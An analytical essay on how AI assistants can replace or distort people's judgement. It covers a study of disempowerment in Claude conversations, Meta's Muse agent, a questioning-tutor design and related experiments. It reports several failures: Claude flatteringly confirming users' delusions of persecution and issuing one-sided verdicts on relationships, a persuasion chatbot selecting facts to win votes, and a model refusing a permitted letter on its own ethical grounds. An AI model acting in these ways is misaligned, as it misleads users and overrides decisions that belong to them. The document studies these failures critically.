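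Whether selected reasons replace someone's judgement therefore depends largely on what else they hear. Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic persuasion works as it should only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. If Marta also talks to the opponents' chatbot, or to a neighbour who has read about the interest, she can weigh the campaign chatbot's case against what they tell her. If the campaign's chatbot is her only source, the campaign can nearly decide her conclusion, even though she does all the reasoning herself. Raising different concerns wouldn't help much, because the chatbot would look for a favourable fact about each one.

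This also helps explain why the conspiracy experiments seem benign. The chatbot's case was one-sided there too, but the participants had known the other side for years and had just written down its best evidence, so the chatbot gave them the arguments they had been missing. Marta had no such stock of arguments when she came to the campaign's chatbot. She could ask it for the best case against the pool, but a chatbot instructed to win may give her a weak one, so she would do better to ask somebody else.

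## Claude users who hand over their own judgements

People can hand over their judgement even when nobody is trying to take it. The swimming pool campaign built its chatbot to win Marta's vote, but a general assistant usually has no stake in how she votes, whether she changes jobs or what she says to her father. She can also ask it whatever she likes, so using it looks very much like deliberate consultation, even if she is letting it decide for her.

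In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for users handing over their judgement in about 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two researchers were from outside the company. They found that the most serious cases were rare, but that users tended to approve of the conversations that put their judgement at risk.

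### Three ways to be disempowered

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* in so far as:

1. the person believes false things about the world;
2. the person judges what is good or right by values that aren't really their own; or
3. the person acts in ways that don't fit what they value.

A conversation with an AI system is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone in any of these directions. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean the lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences.

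Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the land is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or it might describe the land correctly but pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about. In a third version, the person understands the facts and wants to protect the forest, but has little time and asks the assistant to draft a public comment. If they submit a draft that misstates their position, the assistant has distorted their action but not their beliefs or values.

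The person in the third version could still have written the comment themselves, so disempowerment doesn't require losing a skill. Losing a skill doesn't always disempower people either. Those who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS. Sharma and colleagues likewise don't treat changed behaviour as disempowering in itself, since most technology is meant to change what people do, and the change may bring their actions closer to their values. Deference disempowers people only if it leads to false beliefs, values that aren't their own, or actions that don't fit their values. Without these distinctions, the study would have had to count everyone who uses a calculator or follows a doctor's advice as disempowered.

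This makes disempowerment different from replacement of judgement. If Marta copies the assistant's "yes" on the pool without thinking, and that answer happens to be accurate and true to her values, the assistant has replaced her judgement but hasn't disempowered her. An assistant can also disempower her without replacing her judgement. If she wrongly suspects that her neighbours are plotting against her and the assistant agrees, her beliefs become less accurate, but the conclusion was hers to begin with.

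### Rating conversations that nobody read

A transcript seldom shows what a person values or whether they acted on what they were told, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk of disempowerment that a conversation creates. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That creates potential for disempowerment even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

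To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations in place of the researchers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as requests for help with code. That left about 110,000, or 7%. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements and actions. For value judgements, the rating is mild if a user occasionally asks the AI's opinion, moderate if they regularly ask it to decide questions such as whether they are a good person, and severe if they trust only its ethical guidance. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group for the researchers.

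Opus also rated four *amplifying factors*, which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. These were treating the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it for daily life, and being vulnerable, for instance during a bereavement or a mental health crisis. In general, the more severe the factor, the more often the conversation had at least moderate disempowerment potential.

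To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is accurate enough to show broad patterns but leaves the rarest categories uncertain. Opus rated about 13,000 conversations as having moderate potential to distort the user's actions and about 250 as having severe potential. Rating 2% of the moderate cases one level too high could have produced all the severe ones. Errors in the other direction would have hidden severe cases, so the severe rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

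### How a low rate becomes a large number

Anthropic also published a summary of the study, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026). The rates in this table come from Anthropic, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 |
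| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

Sharma and colleagues made the first of these calculations themselves. They found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, and assumed a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

The three figures count conversations, not people, and shouldn't be added together because one conversation can appear in more than one row. If severe cases occurred at random, someone who talked to an assistant three times a day would have one of the first kind about once every fourteen months. In practice, a few people probably have many such conversations and most have none, but the study couldn't follow individual users across conversations.

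The potential for disempowerment varies a lot with the subject of the conversation. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, as did about 5% each of those about health and those about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which was the subject of about 40% of conversations. A low overall rate therefore largely reflects how many people use Claude for programming, and is weak evidence that asking about a marriage is safe.

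The calculation also assumes that a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would behave like Claude and attract similar users. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary between companies, and later tests of how chatbots respond to delusions support this. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 13.2 for dismissing evidence against a user's beliefs, compared with 1.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Models from the same company can also differ. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), the older GPT-4o scored nearly 7 for the intensity of its harmful behaviour in ChatGPT, and GPT-5 scored about 2, though the gap was much smaller in open-ended intellectual conversations. The number for any chatbot could therefore be several times higher or lower than 76,000.

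### Agreeing with suspicions and scripting messages

When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them. It made things up much less often. AI researchers call the tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. Some users thought that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and offered technical glitches and ordinary events at work as evidence. Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users' theories grew more elaborate.

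In these serious failures, the user supplies the conclusion and the assistant repeats it with more confidence. The user loses the pushback that a sensible friend would have offered. This doesn't fit the usual picture of AI replacing human judgement.

In conversations about values, Claude comes closer to replacing the user's judgement. Users asked whether they had been wrong, whether a partner loved them or who was to blame for a quarrel, and Claude gave confident verdicts, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. Users rarely disputed these verdicts. They sometimes pushed back when Claude told them what to do, but they accepted its advice much more often.

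The clearest examples of people handing over their judgement involve private messages. Some users asked Claude again and again what to say to someone they were dating. It gave them the exact words, the emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. They sent the message, came back with the reply and asked for the next one. Others did the same with former partners and relatives. Some regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (An AI model wrote the summaries that contain these remarks, so they illustrate what users said and may not be exact.)

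Suppose Marta quarrels with her father about the pool and wants to tell him that she is worried about his money. She asks an assistant what to text him, and it writes a firm, articulate message about respecting her boundaries. She sends it, and her father, who has never heard her talk like that, doesn't reply. Nothing in the message was false and she could have changed any word of it, but the assistant decided that the quarrel was about her boundaries.

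Opus detected evidence that users regretted something they had done because of Claude in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. It detected evidence that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100. Some of these users had gone on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. Both figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chat to report how things turned out.

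The paper found no cases in which Claude had demonstrably changed a user's values. But a case counted only if the user adopted a value from Claude and then disowned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values an assistant had thoroughly replaced would have no reason to disown them, so this method is least able to detect the most complete replacement.

Anthropic emphasises that these users weren't "passively manipulated", because they asked for the verdicts and scripts and Claude went along. That fairly describes most of the conversations. However, about 1 in 300 conversations in the study showed signs of severe vulnerability, and "voluntarily" overstates how freely someone acts in the middle of a crisis. Anthropic also decides, through training, how readily Claude goes along, so one company's choices affected how all these conversations went, even though no operator chose what any of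 the users should conclude.

### What users' ratings reveal

Claude's users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 of them, from October 2024 to November 2025, to look for changes over time. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply from about June 2025.

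The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, so the new models can't fully explain it. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given people fewer technical failures to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

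Users gave a thumbs up to about 80% of all rated conversations, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. This difference is the study's most quoted finding, but timing may explain it. The share of positive ratings across all conversations rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025. Conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same months, so they would tend to have above-average ratings even if users liked them no better than other conversations at the time. Comparing conversations from the same month would show how much of the gap remains.

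People who regretted their actions gave lower ratings, but this is almost true by definition, because the classifier counted these cases only if the user expressed regret. More revealingly, people who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. They didn't know anything had gone wrong, so their ratings gave no sign of the problem.

### Bad incentives or a wish to defer?

Sharma and colleagues offer two interpretations of these ratings. One is that training on short-term approval rewards the wrong thing. Developers commonly ask people which of two replies they prefer, train a *preference model* to predict such choices, and train the assistant to write replies that this model scores highly. If people enjoy hearing that they are right, the assistant may learn to tell them so. The problem is worse because people judge a reply before they see its consequences. Marta would probably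 have given her message a thumbs up before her father failed to answer it.

The researchers tested one of these preference models, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They invented 360 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. If the preference model tended to score disempowering replies higher, picking the top-scoring reply from a larger set should have produced more of them, but the rate hardly changed. So this preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies. A preference model trained only on users' approval might do worse.

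The other interpretation is that people consistently want to defer. Someone who dreads difficult conversations might be glad to have an assistant write their messages, and still be glad a year later. If the messages express what the person means, then the person hasn't been disempowered by the study's own definition. Deferring can also be reasonable when the adviser is more reliable. An assistant that refused to help such a person in order to protect their autonomy would be imposing its developer's idea of a good life, which is what critics of nudging object to.

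Some of the replies users liked may also simply have been good advice. In the test of the preference model, a direct answer to a moral question counted as disempowering, while a reply that sent users back to their own values did not. If Marta asks whether she was wrong to shout at her father, "yes, and you should apologise" may be what a good friend would tell her. The study's grader sometimes judged identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". Marta might reasonably prefer the advice without that phrase.

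Later research gives some reason to doubt that the wish to defer is stable. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who ask chatbots to settle subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a relationship. The researchers collected 140,000 messages from 52 volunteers and gave each volunteer a report on their own use. The volunteers had underestimated how often they asked for such verdicts. Many were surprised and unhappy to see the figures, and said they intended to ask less often.

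This group is small, and showing people a report on how often they let a chatbot judge their lives is likely to make them disapprove. Their good intentions may not last. But Cheng and colleagues also analysed messages from 1,015 people in a longer study and found that those who talked to sycophantic or biased models asked for more verdicts. If that is right, the assistant partly creates the wish to defer, and a developer can't defend its behaviour by saying that it only gives people what they already wanted.

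People often have mixed feelings about this. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a lawyer in Israel described using AI to save time on contracts but fearing they would lose the ability to read alone. Most users also don't seem to want to defer about everything. Anthropic gave researchers at Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab access to aggregated data on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. According to Anthropic, they found that over half involved handing Claude a consequential task, but that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters and usually adapted what Claude wrote.

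Both interpretations can be true, of different people or of the same person on different days. There is good evidence that many people defer more than they would choose to if they could see themselves doing it. The evidence that training caused this is weaker, because nobody has compared assistants that differ only in whether they were trained on short-term approval and tracked their users for months.

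### Making Claude less agreeable

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026, users asked what they should do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic has since tried to reduce the problem.

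Arguing with Claude didn't protect users from sycophancy. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which users pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. One would expect a person with independent judgement to push back, and this works well when an adviser gives way only to good arguments. But if the adviser gives way to pressure, people can keep their original opinion and wrongly believe that it stood up to scrutiny.

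Anthropic used these patterns to write practice conversations for training its next models. In a test where models continued real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the whole improvement.

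Less flattery would help most with false beliefs. It would do less for Marta, whose assistant wrote a competent message that wasn't her own, without flattering her. Anthropic accepts that reducing sycophancy isn't sufficient, and adds that its safeguards mostly apply to one exchange at a time, whereas people hand over their judgement across many. Using AI less may not solve the problem either. In Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used it. That is only a correlation, and people who are doing well may find it easier to use AI thoughtfully.

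Developers could also ask for ratings later. If Marta's assistant asked her after a week whether she was glad she had sent the message, her answer would be a much better guide for training than a thumbs up on the day. But this would work only for mistakes that people come to recognise. The users who believed they had uncovered a conspiracy were still grateful after acting on that belief, so training on their later ratings would still reward the same replies. In cases like theirs, somebody has to check whether the belief is true.

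## Two designs for a personal assistant: Meta's constant agent and the questioning tutor

Claude could give users a verdict or a script only after they started a conversation. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is building an assistant that keeps working even when nobody has asked it anything. Koralus proposes an assistant that helps mainly by asking questions. Both assistants are meant to serve the individual user instead of a central planner, and both would need a lot of information about that user.

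### Meta's personal agent

In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out the company's plan in a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.) Everyone would have an AI system that knew them deeply, understood their goals and helped them become the person they wanted to be. Zuckerberg expected glasses to become people's main computers because they can see what the wearer sees, hear what the wearer hears and interact with the wearer all day.

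Zuckerberg gave more detail in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. The agent would work around the clock on its user's relationships, health, career, finances, home and hobbies. His own agent monitors his sleep and gives him feedback as he trains. It also plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at the weekend, and orders the ingredients.

Zuckerberg presents this as the alternative to central control. He says there is no one right way to live, so he wants people to direct AI towards their own goals. He also thinks powerful AI is dangerous mainly when few people have it. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everybody had one.

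He therefore defines alignment as making agents share their user's goals and values rather than the company's, within legal and safety limits. He complains that one leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. If this happened, the model applied its own standard to a question the user was entitled to decide.

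### Does giving everyone an agent spread power?

Giving everyone an agent would widen access to AI without necessarily giving people more control over it. Brandtzaeg (2026), in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, points out that the companies that own the infrastructure will still decide which models exist, how they behave and what personalisation is possible. He calls the result an "illusion of decentralization". Zuckerberg's lawyer example has the same problem. If everyone in Marta's town had a lawyer from one firm, nobody would be outmatched in court, but that firm would have great influence over how the town settled its disputes.

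Zuckerberg's partial answer is that several companies should build models with different values, and that developers should be free to run and modify open models. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with him about open models. But he adds that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the models were open (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

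Zuckerberg also argues that nobody will trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it works against them, so if billions of people use and scrutinise these agents, developers must have solved alignment with individuals. That doesn't follow, because users can't always tell when an agent works against them. They can spot one that books the wrong flight, but Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations that put their judgement at risk. Billions of people also use social media feeds, which doesn't show that the feeds serve their users' interests.

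The harshest critic is Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation. He told Chan and Ortutay that Meta's path is ultimately one of "human replacement and disempowerment". His earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), argues that AI combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence could do whatever people do, and would gradually take over their work, thinking and decisions, and finally control of civilisation. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which can be very capable but lacks that combination and stays under human control.

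Aguirre's criticism concerns the superintelligence that Meta hopes to build, and it is much weaker against an agent that reserves restaurant tables. He also uses "replacement" to mean more than replacing one person's judgement. But autonomy still matters on this smaller scale, because an agent that acts without being asked leaves its user fewer decisions to make.

Zuckerberg replies that many agents with competing goals would keep one another in check. He concedes that a self-improving system with a fraction of the world's computing power might outweigh everyone else's AI combined. He proposes that companies devote most of their computing power to goals that people set. Even if this worked, it would only protect people from one dominant AI system, and Marta could still let her own agent run her life.

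### What Meta has released

Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says Muse "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". According to Newsroom America's *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), people can connect Muse to their Google accounts, bank accounts and other services, then have it fill out forms, make reservations and pay bills. Zuckerberg said in late September that "millions" had tried it.

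Much of the plan was still only a promise at that point.

| Part of the plan | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| An agent that acts through the user's accounts | Released, for people aged 18 and over |
| A separate virtual computer for each user's agent | Released |
| An open model that can run on a personal computer | Released in August |
| A private mode that hides the user's data even from Meta | Announced as coming soon |
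| Real-time voice conversations with Muse | Announced |
| Muse on smart glasses and on the Muse Charm, a small wearable screen | Announced, with the Charm due by the end of the year |
| Superintelligence | A goal |

The private mode would resolve one serious worry, that Meta could exploit what Marta tells her agent. Until she can use it, she has to rely on settings. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta's new motto* that Muse lets Meta train its models on people's interactions by default, though they can turn this off. The earlier evidence about pensions and feeds suggests that many people will leave it on.

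Fried also reports that Meta sells Muse subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Most people will probably use the free version, from which Zuckerberg expects to profit by "taking a small fee from transactions". This may be better for users than targeted advertising, but it would give Meta a reason to prefer agents that find things for people to buy, even if Meta never saw any of Marta's data. Nothing published so far shows that Muse favours purchases.

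### An assistant modelled on a philosophy tutor

Koralus thinks that nudging by AI would stop people learning from their own decisions, and he models his alternative on a good philosophy tutor. The tutor's opinions affect which questions come up, but the aim is for students to consider the main questions about a subject and reach a view that doesn't depend on ignoring them. The student and tutor can both gain from this even if they disagree at the end.

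Koralus argues that a question can change someone's mind without making the new view any less their own. Suppose a student thinks knowledge is true belief with a good justification. The tutor asks whether someone knows it is noon if they look at a stopped clock at noon and it happens to show twelve. That person has a true belief and a good reason for it, but most students decide by their own standards that the person doesn't know it is noon, and give up the definition.

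Koralus calls the goal *erotetic equilibrium*, from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in erotetic equilibrium if it would survive the relevant further questions, whether or not anyone has asked them. If he has stocked his fridge carefully, he can eat whatever he finds there, because he would probably make the same choice after considering questions about his health and the trouble of going shopping. If the fridge contains only cake and champagne, his easiest choice wouldn't survive those questions.

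People only have to consider relevant questions. Someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to consider whether better friends are eating at another table, and a biologist doesn't have to rule out that a demon is faking the results. Koralus thinks that communities gradually learn which questions matter, and he calls a community's shared set of such questions an *inquiry complex*. Philosophers who disagree about free will can often agree on whether an essay about it is good, because they agree on which questions it has to address. Other groups, such as nurses, beekeepers and people who have moved house for work, presumably have inquiry complexes too.

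The assistant would draw on the inquiry complexes of communities that its user chose to join. Koralus also wants users to own their assistants, control the setup and be able to block unauthorised changes. People could choose among competing assistants and sets of questions, and the system would protect their privacy well enough to safeguard freedom of thought. Koralus accepts that the proposal poses hard technical problems.

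### Marta's job offer

Suppose a company in another city offers Marta a job that pays $12,000 a year more than her present one. Her father would be a four-hour drive away. A constant agent of the kind Zuckerberg describes might handle the offer like this:

1. The agent finds the offer in her inbox before she has read it.
2. It works out what she wants. She has told it twice that she would like to earn more. Her calendar shows lunch with her father every Sunday, but nothing in her accounts records how much those lunches matter to her.
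3. It compares salaries, rents and promotion prospects, and finds that she would probably be much better off within five years.
4. It recommends accepting, with a draft reply and three suitable flats.
5. She approves. The agent sends the reply, books a removal van and sets up a weekly video call with her father.

With the tutor, she might reach the same decision by another route:

1. Marta describes the offer and says she is inclined to accept because of the money.
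2. The assistant draws on what people who have moved for work, and people with ageing parents, have learned to ask. How much of the raise would be left after the extra costs? Who would help her father if he fell ill? Would she want the job at her present salary?
3. She asks the assistant to do the sum. Tax takes $3,000 of the raise, higher rent takes $6,600, and driving home every other weekend takes $2,340. She would be $60 a year better off.
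4. Money no longer seems a good reason to go, at least for now. But she realises that she would want the job at her present salary, because it is the work she trained for. She rings her father, who says he would rather see her twice a month than have her stay out of duty.
5. She considers what she would do if the job ended after a year. It doesn't change her mind, and she accepts.

If the employer then changed the offer to a dull management post with an even higher salary, the agent would favour the new post more strongly. After her conversation with the tutor, Marta would see at once that her main reason for going had disappeared. She might also notice this after reading the agent's recommendation, but the agent would not have prompted her to think about it.

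This example favours the tutor, because a better agent might also have asked about the Sunday lunches, and a worse tutor might have dwelt on details such as removal insurance. Once Marta has decided to go, she also has to find a flat, and the agent would be far more useful for that. She could sensibly use a tutor to decide whether to go and an agent to carry out the decision.

Brandtzaeg would object to both designs. He values human relationships partly because other people resist us and make demands on us, which a personal agent doesn't do. An assistant can remind her that her father has something to lose if she moves, but it can't take his place in the conversation.

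### Who chooses the questions?

A tutor can also influence a decision through its choice of questions. If it asked Marta only about loneliness, her father's health and the risk of redundancy, it could talk her out of the job without asserting anything. This might be harder to notice than the campaign chatbot's selection of facts, because questions seem to leave the conclusion open.

Koralus warns that a sophist, who argues to win, can look a lot like a philosopher, and that asking questions doesn't by itself protect anyone's autonomy. The questions must help people reach judgements that would last, so the assistant must itself seek the truth. But Marchal and colleagues note that today's AI agents aren't explicitly truth-seeking, because they don't independently look for evidence against their own conclusions or revise their core beliefs when they find it.

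His other reply is that the student can answer differently from the tutor. This is a safeguard against loaded questions, but it doesn't help with questions the tutor never asks. The definition of erotetic equilibrium suggests a better check, which is for Marta to take her decision to a second tutor. If one of its questions changed her mind, her first judgement wasn't in equilibrium. A market in tutors would make this check easy, provided they hadn't all learned their questions from the same data.

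Deciding which questions are relevant is harder. Koralus admits that no one can settle this completely, because the limits of an inquiry can themselves be questioned. He leaves it to "communities of truth-seekers", but a community can also protect its members from awkward questions. An online group for ambitious young professionals might never ask about ageing parents, and a group of conspiracy theorists asks plenty of questions that all lead to the same conclusion. If Marta chooses the communities, she may choose those that make her comfortable.

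Letting users ask the questions may not be enough either. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) distinguishes control over the questions from the scope of the inquiry, because people who are free to ask anything may still stay within the framing they were given. Marta could write every question herself and still consider only whether to accept the offer, without thinking of asking her current employer for more interesting work.

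### The cost in time

Questioning also takes time. If Marta spent five minutes answering an assistant's questions about each of twenty decisions a day, she would lose an hour and forty minutes, some of it on choices such as lunch, for which a well-stocked fridge is enough. Koralus replies that people should seek erotetic equilibrium only "weakly", responding to relevant questions when they come up but not searching for every possible one, and that the assistant should keep the mental effort as low as it can.

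This is sensible, but the assistant then has to judge which decisions deserve questions. If it handled the job offer the way it handles lunch, without asking anything, Marta would never know what it might have asked. She could reduce this risk by setting a rule, for example that the assistant should always question her decisions about money, family and work.

Koralus has less to say about people who prefer quick answers. He wants assistants to compete on effectiveness, fit with the user's personality and ease of use. An assistant that told Marta to take the job would probably win on ease of use. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, hardly anyone kept saying "I don't know" once AI advice was available, so an assistant that leaves people undecided for an evening may struggle to keep customers.

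### Guided AI in schools

The longest line of evidence on guided AI comes from education. The early experiment by Bastani and colleagues, with 839 Turkish high school students, found that hints did much less harm than ready answers. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that in the exam without AI, students who had practised with plain GPT-4 scored 0.19 standard deviations below those who had used no AI, while those who had practised with the hint-giving tutor scored 0.01 below. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who had practised with plain GPT-4 did better than about 42% of those who had used no AI, and the average student who had practised with the tutor did better than about half.

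Students who used the tutor ended up no better at mathematics than those who worked without AI. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against reading this result as a learning gain. It contrasts it with a university physics experiment by Kestin and colleagues, in which students learned more in the short term from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a class built around active participation. More recently, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also found a benefit.

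*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) helps explain how ready answers do harm. In its experiment, 354 people worked on fractions, about half with an assistant that would give the solution if they typed "answer?". The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used AI did worse and were more likely to skip problems, although wrong answers carried no penalty. Losing the assistant seems to have reduced both their success and their willingness to try.

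*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys in which 54% of college students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics used AI to support their own reasoning, while 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. A guided tutor matters most for the second group, but they are also the most likely to switch it off.

These studies test whether people can solve a problem without help afterwards. Marta is deciding about a job, not practising a skill, and there is no answer key for her decision. The evidence supports the narrower claim that an assistant can keep people thinking by holding back its answer. It doesn't show whether they then reach judgements that would hold up under further questioning.

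### Making people think first

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to Marta's situation because they involve writing down an opinion. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that won't write anything for people until they have started to think. The 398 participants in their analysis each wrote an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of evidence for and against it. Some wrote alone, some had an ordinary chatbot, and others began with a guided mode meant for teaching, which switched to an ordinary chatbot only when their draft contained a position and at least one supporting argument.

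A fourth group also started in guided mode, but each participant's chatbot unlocked after a delay copied from someone in the third group, whether or not the participant had written anything. This let the researchers separate the effect of thinking first from the effect of waiting.

Everyone then checked short AI-written passages on the same subject for mistakes, without help. People who had to take a position first spent longer on their essays than people with the ordinary chatbot, and found the work more demanding. But they checked the passages faster, and the total time didn't differ significantly between the groups. They spotted errors about as well as the people whose chatbot had unlocked after a delay, and were again quicker.

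This is encouraging about the time required, at least for a task where early effort helps later. It doesn't show that people's opinions were more their own. Su and colleagues also recruited the delayed group separately, so differences between the samples could explain part of the result of that comparison. Nearly all the participants had a degree.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared six ways of making a chatbot harder to use. One, the closest to Koralus's tutor, only asked Socratic questions. Another made people draft their own answer before the chatbot replied. A third blurred the reply unless they held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together. The 24 participants used all six, and an ordinary chatbot, for short pieces of writing.

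All six designs took longer, felt like more work and made people feel that the writing was more their own. If holding down four keys increases people's sense of ownership, that feeling is poor evidence that they did the reasoning. Chen and Gero conclude that added effort helps when it goes into forming or interpreting an answer, but hinders when it goes into managing the interface.

The best moment for an assistant to step in may also depend on the deadline. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to AI helped people's critical thinking when they were short of time, but could harm it when they had enough. Marta should probably think before consulting the assistant if she has two weeks to reply to the job offer, but she may do better to ask for the main considerations straight away if she only has until five o'clock.

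*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) goes further than a questioning tutor. It proposes having several AI systems disagree in front of the user, with one as devil's advocate, so that the user has to decide between them. This would partly address the worry about a single tutor choosing the questions. But it assumes that people will weigh the arguments, and a tired user might just pick the system that sounds most confident.

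### The rules that developers publish

An assistant can leave room for people's own thinking without being a tutor. Two leading developers each discuss this in published documents on how their models should behave.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks Claude to protect users' epistemic autonomy. Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people. Nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and recognises that someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in programming.

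OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, in October 2026. It now lists human agency among five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The document's foundation, however, is faithfulness to human intent. A new passage explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

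The documents are similar in spirit but start from different concerns. The passages in Anthropic's constitution are largely about how Claude might affect people's thinking, while OpenAI's document begins with what people are trying to do. Suppose Marta, worn out after a week of worrying, asks an assistant just to tell her whether to take the job. Faithfulness to her intent seems to favour telling her, while concern for her independent thinking seems to favour asking about her father first. But neither document clearly rules out either reply, since she might endorse a straight answer on reflection, and a good question might help her choose.

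Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Marta's request is a hard case because both answering and asking questions could be wrong. Always answering would encourage her to hand over the decision, while always asking questions would ignore what she said she wanted.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI defends its emphasis on following instructions. It argues that a company that trained its models to follow only the instructions it thought would benefit society would end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Zuckerberg makes a similar argument for Meta's agent. Both companies are right that such training would give them too much power, but deciding how a model infers somebody's intentions from a year of messages also gives them a good deal of power.

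### How to tell whether models follow the rules

A published rule is evidence of what a company wants, but its models may behave differently. OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Reuters story. Alongside *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company released some early results on how well its models followed a previous version.

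Tests of single replies can miss the problem. *SafeTutors* (2026) examined 11 models as tutors for failures such as giving away complete solutions or giving in when a student pressed for the answer. The average rate of teaching failures was 17.7% in single replies and 77.8% in longer conversations. A model could follow a rule about independent thinking in its first answer to Marta and no longer follow it by the tenth.

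A good test would therefore use long conversations about decisions like hers. Researchers could give a model many versions of the job offer, changing one thing at a time. If Marta's father became ill, or she mentioned that she hated management, the advice should change. If only the company's financial interest changed, for example because one option earned it a transaction fee, the advice should stay the same. Researchers could also check whether the model mentions an option Marta overlooked, and whether it still does so after she says she just wants an answer.

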